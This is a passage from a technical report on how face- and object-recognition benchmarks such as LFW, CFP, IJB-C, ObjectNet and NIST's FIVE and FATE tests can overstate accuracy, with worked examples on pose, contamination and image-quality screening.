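The best-known public face test, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2007) collected them from news articles on the web to capture the natural variety that laboratory collections lacked. But they kept only faces that an automatic program, the Viola-Jones detector, had found, which left few side views and few views from above or below. News articles also seldom contain very dark or harshly lit faces. Huang and colleagues acknowledged these limits from the start. According to the LFW home page, strong occlusion is also not a major part of the set, and the set is not a thorough check of commercial products.

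The standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs in ten equal parts, and half the pairs show the same person. Testers choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on nine parts, apply it to the tenth, repeat this for each part and average the results. Accuracy counts a false match and a false non-match as equally bad. Because only 3,000 pairs show different people, one false match means a rate of one in 3,000, so the test cannot show whether a system reaches the false match rate of one in a million that NIST commonly requires.

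In many of the non-matching pairs, the two people are also easy to tell apart. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues report in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) that the average age difference is 4.9 years in matching pairs and 14.9 years in non-matching pairs. A program could therefore do better than chance by comparing ages alone.

Scores rose quickly. *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition* (2011) gives 72% as the first result clearly better than guessing and reports 91.3% for its own system. *DeepVisage* (2017) reached 99.62%. In an October 2025 comparison, a standard research network scored 99.83%, or about ten errors in 6,000 pairs.

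Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels. The LFW home page lists seven "matching" pairs that actually show two different people, although its text gives the number as six. The maintainers leave these labels uncorrected so that new scores can be compared with old ones. A system that judged every face correctly would therefore score only 99.88%. Three of *DeepVisage*'s apparent errors were correct answers to wrongly labelled pairs. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) found other problems in LFW and in another collection, CelebA. For instance, some people appear only in black-and-white photographs, so a program could match their pictures without using the face.

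A network can also score well because its training data included people in the test. Huang and colleagues put different people in LFW's training and test sets, but developers now train on much larger web collections that include many of the same celebrities. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024) found 2,009 people from the LFW test in MS1MV2, a widely used training set, and concludes that this overlap inflates measured accuracy. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) reports an order-of-magnitude inflation at low false match rates.

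### Sets that concentrate on pose

Sengupta and colleagues' 2016 comparison of people and networks used Celebrities in Frontal-Profile (CFP), a collection of 7,000 photographs of 500 people. Its CFP-FF test pairs two frontal photographs, and its CFP-FP test pairs a frontal photograph with a profile. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) treats the two tests as a natural experiment, because the people are the same and only the pose differs. It also compares LFW with XQLFW, which uses the same people and pairing scheme as LFW but degrades one picture in each pair.

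Cross-Pose LFW (CPLFW) forms new pairs of LFW people with larger differences in pose. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tests specialised face networks and openly available multimodal models on LFW, CPLFW and both CFP tests, among others. Each multimodal model received two pictures and had to answer yes or no to whether they showed the same person, so guessing would score 50%.

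| Accuracy | LFW | CPLFW | CFP-FF | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face network trained on real faces (MS1MV2) | 99.83% | 92.08% | 99.99% | 98.27% |
| Face network trained on synthetic faces | 98.27% | 85.60% | 98.86% | 92.24% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.28% | 75.28% | 93.11% | 86.93% |
| InternVL3-38B | 90.10% | 71.20% | 84.40% | 72.50% |

The two face networks differ by less than 2 points on LFW but by 6 points or more on CPLFW and CFP-FP, so LFW alone would make them look nearly equivalent. The stronger one makes about 1 error in 7,000 frontal pairs and about 121 in 7,000 pairs where one picture is a profile. Its lower accuracy on CPLFW than on CFP-FP does not mean that CPLFW has harder poses, because the two sets also differ in their people, picture quality and pairs. It was also trained on MS1MV2, which contains many of the people in LFW and therefore in CPLFW.

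Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest average of the multimodal models, and its error rate roughly doubled from frontal pairs to profile pairs. Age was harder for it than pose, and it scored 66% on pairs of photographs taken about 30 years apart. Some models did no better than guessing. LLaVA-v1.5-7b scored exactly 50% on every set, which is what any model scores if it gives the same answer to every pair. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could not test commercial models because of the licences on the photographs, so these results do not apply to the leading models of 2026. A yes-or-no answer also has no threshold to adjust, so it is unsuitable for a bank or border agency that must hold the false match rate at a chosen level.

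*Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (2024) introduced Eclipse, a lighting test that pairs under- and overexposed faces while limiting differences in facial hair. Its photographs come from outside the popular web collections, so the people in them are new to networks trained on those collections. Fifteen models scored lower on Eclipse and its two companion sets, which test facial hair and twins, than on the common tests.

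### Sets that mix stills and video

The IARPA Janus benchmarks, IJB-B and IJB-C, cover a wider range of conditions. IJB-B contains 21,798 still images and 55,026 video frames of 1,845 people, with labels for properties such as occlusion and skin tone. IJB-C expands this to 3,531 people and adds stronger occlusion. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used 8,010,270 comparisons from the standard protocol, enough to measure accuracy at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

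These benchmarks compare sets of pictures instead of single pictures. A simple system averages the embeddings in each set, which helps if the pictures vary but can fail if most of them are nearly identical. In the invented embeddings from the start of the report, the average of Anna's first frontal photograph and her profile has a similarity of 0.72 to her second frontal photograph. If the set contains the same frontal photograph and nine copies of the profile, as a video might, the similarity falls to 0.27 because the profiles outweigh the frontal photograph.

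*On the Burstiness of Faces in Set* (2025) examined the 5,000 of IJB-C's 23,124 image sets whose pictures were most similar to one another. Performance on these sets was sharply lower than on the whole benchmark, where scores were high. A high IJB-C score therefore depends partly on having varied pictures of each person, which a single passport portrait does not provide.

### Proposals for synthetic faces and compressed video

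Collections of real faces raise privacy problems, and some publishers have withdrawn theirs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues asked whether computer-generated faces could replace them. They ran 24 networks on 12 synthetic sets and seven real ones, then checked whether the synthetic sets put the networks in the same order. Their main measure of this was Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

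where n is the number of networks and d is the difference between a network's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If two tests rank four networks identically except that two neighbours change places, Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

The synthetic sets MorphFace and Vec2Face ranked networks much as the seven real sets did, each with an agreement score of 0.87 averaged over those sets and four error measures. ControlFace10k, designed specifically for testing, scored −0.52, so it tended to rank better networks lower. The best synthetic sets agreed less well with the real ones at the strictest setting, where no false match is allowed.

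Ranking 24 networks correctly is easier when some are much weaker than others, as here, than when all are close to the best. Some of the networks had also been trained on faces from HyperFace and IDiff-Face, two of the synthetic test sets. A synthetic set that ranks networks well may still poorly estimate how many errors each makes on profile views.

The Brazilian video benchmark UFPR-PEs keeps real, difficult pictures. Diano and colleagues cut each video to 30 seconds and checked every extracted frame by hand. Rank-one accuracy was 99.97% on the easy frames and 98.97% on the medium ones, so the hardest 5% account for about 88% of the errors, but you can't see this from the overall score. The researchers defined hard frames as those with low similarity scores, which partly explains why the area under the curve for these frames is only 0.44, worse than guessing. Defining them by measured yaw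 or occlusion would avoid this circularity.

### ObjectNet

ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the most influential attempt to correct for photographers' habits in object recognition. They asked people to photograph household objects at home and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. They chose these conditions at random, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. This breaks the usual links between an object, its orientation and its surroundings, and a classifier cannot rely on chairs being upright or frying pans being in kitchens. The licence allows the pictures to be used only for testing a model, not for adjusting it.

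ObjectNet has 18,574 pictures in the 113 categories it shares with ImageNet. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the best classifiers of the time scored about 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The two datasets differ in more than viewpoint, although this drop is often attributed to unusual viewpoints. ImageNet pictures often show a single object, whereas an ObjectNet picture may show a teapot on a crowded worktop. A classifier that answers "toaster" for that picture may be marked wrong even though it has correctly named another object in view.

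Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, tested the effect of clutter by showing classifiers only the contents of a box drawn around each labelled object. Accuracy rose by about 10% but remained far below the ImageNet scores. If that means 10 percentage points, clutter accounts for roughly a quarter of the reported fall, though the estimate is imprecise because Borji could not run the original test code. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) used the same boxes with much larger networks and also found a solid improvement. The rest of the fall comes from rotation, viewpoint, background and differences in the cameras and objects. Researchers can separate these causes by comparing groups of ObjectNet pictures whose photographers received different instructions, but not by comparing ObjectNet with ImageNet.

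Later models have much smaller gaps, at least on average. EVA-CLIP-18B, an 18-billion-parameter network trained on captioned pictures, averaged 83.6% across ImageNet, four ImageNet variants and ObjectNet, only 0.2 points below its score on ImageNet alone (*EVA-CLIP-18B*, 2024). But the variants include drawings and other renditions, and a high score on those can offset a lower one on ObjectNet, so the small gap doesn't measure tolerance to viewpoint. Comparisons with 2019 results also require the same list of possible labels, since choosing among 113 is easier than choosing among 1,000.

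*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) shows why results for separate factors matter. It used ImageNet pictures labelled for ten ways an object can look unusual, and compared each model's accuracy on each factor with the accuracy its overall score would predict. CLIP models did better than other networks on six factors, including colour, texture and size, but worse on pose and on partly visible objects.

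### Photographs or rendered pictures

With rendered images, a tester can change one factor at a time and set the exact angle, as Alcorn and colleagues did with their 3D objects. In ObjectNet, the angle depends on how carefully a volunteer followed the instructions.

Rendered tests look artificial and contain few objects. Testers can partly control for the artificial appearance by also rendering ordinary views and measuring how much accuracy falls between those and the unusual views, as Abbas and Deny did. Photographs also contain combinations that a designer might not think to render, such as a bicycle leaning behind a wet window. A rendered test is therefore better for finding which change causes an error, and a photographic test is better for estimating how often errors occur, if its pictures resemble those the system will receive.

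### How an average can hide a bad angle

Suppose two systems take a test with 1,000 pictures, most of them nearly frontal.

| Yaw | Pictures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 700 | 96% | 99% |
| 30–60° | 200 | 94% | 95% |
| 60–90° | 100 | 90% | 67% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 95% | 95% |

Both systems answer 950 pictures correctly, but at 60 to 90 degrees of yaw, System B makes 33 errors and System A makes 10. If a corridor camera took 700 pictures at 60 to 90 degrees and 100 at 0 to 30, reversing the test's proportions, System A would be right 91.4% of the time and System B 75.8%. On a test with only nearly frontal faces, System B would score higher.

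Testers should plot accuracy against angle and report the lowest accuracy as well as the average. For face recognition, they should keep one threshold for all angles, as NIST did in its 2017 challenge, because a separate threshold for each angle would hide a rise in false matches. They also need to know the true angles. If software estimates the angles with errors of 10 degrees, frontal and turned faces end up in the wrong groups, and a sharp fall in accuracy looks gradual.

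Measured accuracy at the worst angle is also less certain than the average across angles. With 100 pictures, a measured accuracy of 67% is compatible with a true value from about 58% to 76%. If a tester divides the angles into 18 groups of 100 pictures, and the true accuracy is 90% in every group, the worst group will typically score about 84% by chance. Testers therefore need many pictures at each angle to measure worst-angle accuracy reliably.

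Engstrom and colleagues used a stricter worst-case test, which counts a picture as correct only if the network recognises every altered version of it. For example, a network might be tested on ten objects, each rendered at the same ten angles, and fail on each object at exactly one angle, which differs for each object. Its accuracy would be 90% both on average and at every angle, but no object would pass the strict test. Accuracy by angle is more useful for a camera that receives whatever view occurs, and the strict score is more useful for a system that someone may try to fool.

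Testing people on the same pictures helps show whether an error was avoidable. If people also fail on a view, the picture may not contain enough information. Human scores depend on the test conditions, and people in Ollikka and colleagues' study did far worse when they saw the pictures only briefly. Familiar faces can inflate human scores, as can questions that people can answer without looking at the face. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* removed many of these questions before using LFW and CelebA pictures.

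### Combined changes

Most tests vary one condition or leave all of them uncontrolled. Measuring combinations takes far more pictures. Six ranges of yaw, four kinds of light, four kinds of covering and three resolutions give 288 combinations. At an FNMR of 1%, a tester needs 1,000 genuine pairs per combination to expect even ten errors in each, or 288,000 pairs in all. In Abbas and Deny's study of objects, the chance of success under combined conditions was roughly the product of the chances under each condition alone. This would need testing for faces, because a mask and a profile view, for example, partly hide the same features.

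### Recognising people in video

NIST's Face in Video Evaluation measures some combinations of these conditions as they occur in practice. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes the 2024 round, in which 11 developers submitted 31 algorithms. Each algorithm takes the people in a video clip and searches for them in a gallery made mostly from still photographs. The footage in the table dates from the 2015 round, so the improvement comes from the software, not better cameras.

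| Footage | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 | False positives allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 9% | 0% | 1 |
| Luggage area | 45% | 0% | 1 |
| Public space | 26% | 1% | 10 |
| Sports arena | 24% | 3% | 200 |
| Concourse | 35% | 5% | 10 |
| Television journalism | 62% | 20% | 100 |

The thresholds allow a certain number of false positives in each collection of footage, so the rows are not directly comparable. The collections also contain few people. With 250 people at the boarding gate, the true miss rate could still be about 1% even if the measured rate is zero. The journalism clips remain difficult because the celebrities often face well away from the camera, and their gallery pictures are uncontrolled too.

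The test counts a search as successful if the system finds the person at any point in the clip. Someone who walks past in profile but glances at the camera once may give the algorithm one good frame, so a low miss rate on video does not prove that the algorithm can handle profiles. Hom and colleagues also included people who never face the camera. More frames also create more chances of a false match. The slides mention the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false positives, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission banned the company from using facial surveillance for five years.

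The 2024 round added long-range footage, including video from drones. Systems could recognise cooperative people through a long lens at 300 metres, even in strongly turbulent air, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

### Pictures from police searches

Police run face recognition searches with whatever picture a case provides, such as a frame from a shop camera or a photograph of a screen. The picture may be dark, blurred, compressed and taken from above, and an officer may crop or edit it before the search. A limited search of published work in October 2026 found no error rates for a representative sample of such pictures.

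Police records would make a biased benchmark even if researchers could use them. To score a search, researchers must know who is in the picture, and the police are more likely to establish this when the search succeeds. If the software misses the right person and no other evidence turns up, the case can't be scored. The remaining cases would make the software look better than it is. Staged recordings with volunteers avoid this problem, but their designers have to guess which cameras, distances and kinds of editing are typical.

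### Software that detects a bad image

Since 2022, NIST has also tested software that looks for specific defects in face photographs. *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) gives the example of a program that measures a yaw of 20 degrees in a passport photograph and prompts the person to face forward. Other checks cover glasses, exposure, blur, occlusion and an open mouth.

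To score these programs, NIST needs the true size of each defect. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024) obtained it by placing cameras at known angles, measuring pictures by hand, or adding a known amount of blur or exposure change. In March 2024, NIST found a systematic error in one set of pictures and raised all its "true" pitch values by 10 degrees. The sets range from 30 pictures for occlusion to 12,000 for roll.

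The smallest average errors in estimating yaw were 6.3, 10.8 and 2.9 degrees on the three yaw sets. In the second set, people turned their heads to look at a target, and some may have moved their eyes part of the way instead, which would make the recorded angle wrong. Even an error of 3 degrees is large when the passport standard allows only 5 degrees of yaw. NIST counts a missed face as an error of 45 degrees, so on full profiles a program that finds no face gets a better score than one that estimates 40 degrees.

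Some programs also give one overall quality score, which should be low for pictures that recognition systems will fail to match. NIST tests this by discarding the lowest-scoring pictures and measuring the FNMR of the rest. Yang illustrates the method with eight genuine pairs, of which three fail to match. The table shows the first three discards.

| Pictures discarded | FNMR using the quality scores | FNMR with perfect quality scores |
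|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| 1 | 2 of 7 (28.6%) | 2 of 7 (28.6%) |
| 2 | 2 of 6 (33.3%) | 1 of 6 (16.7%) |
| 3 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Discarding a picture that would have matched makes the result worse. In NIST's tests, kiosk photographs generally had a higher false non-match rate (FNMR) than border-entry photographs when the software discarded only a small share of the pictures, such as 5%.

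### Detecting a defect and rejecting the picture

A program may correctly detect that a head is turned even though the recognition system could still match the face. Suppose 100 of 1,000 travellers turn their heads, and the recognition system wrongly rejects 1% of frontal faces and 10% of turned ones. The table compares three ways of handling the turned faces. In the last row, 95 of those 100 travellers face the camera on the second attempt.

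| Policy | Pictures refused | False non-matches | FNMR | Travellers not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every picture | 0 | 19 | 1.9% | 19 |
| Refuse turned faces | 100 | 9 | 1.0% | 109 |
| Refuse turned faces and retake | 5 | 10 | 1.0% | 15 |

Refusing turned faces lowers the FNMR to 1% whether or not people get a second attempt. If they don't get one, the system refuses 90 people it would have recognised, so a buyer needs to know the number of refusals as well as the FNMR.

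Nobody can retake an old photograph or a frame from a security camera. With these images, a defect detector can help software choose the best frame or warn an examiner that a candidate match came from a poor picture. Automatically rejecting poor pictures would also discard searches that might have succeeded.
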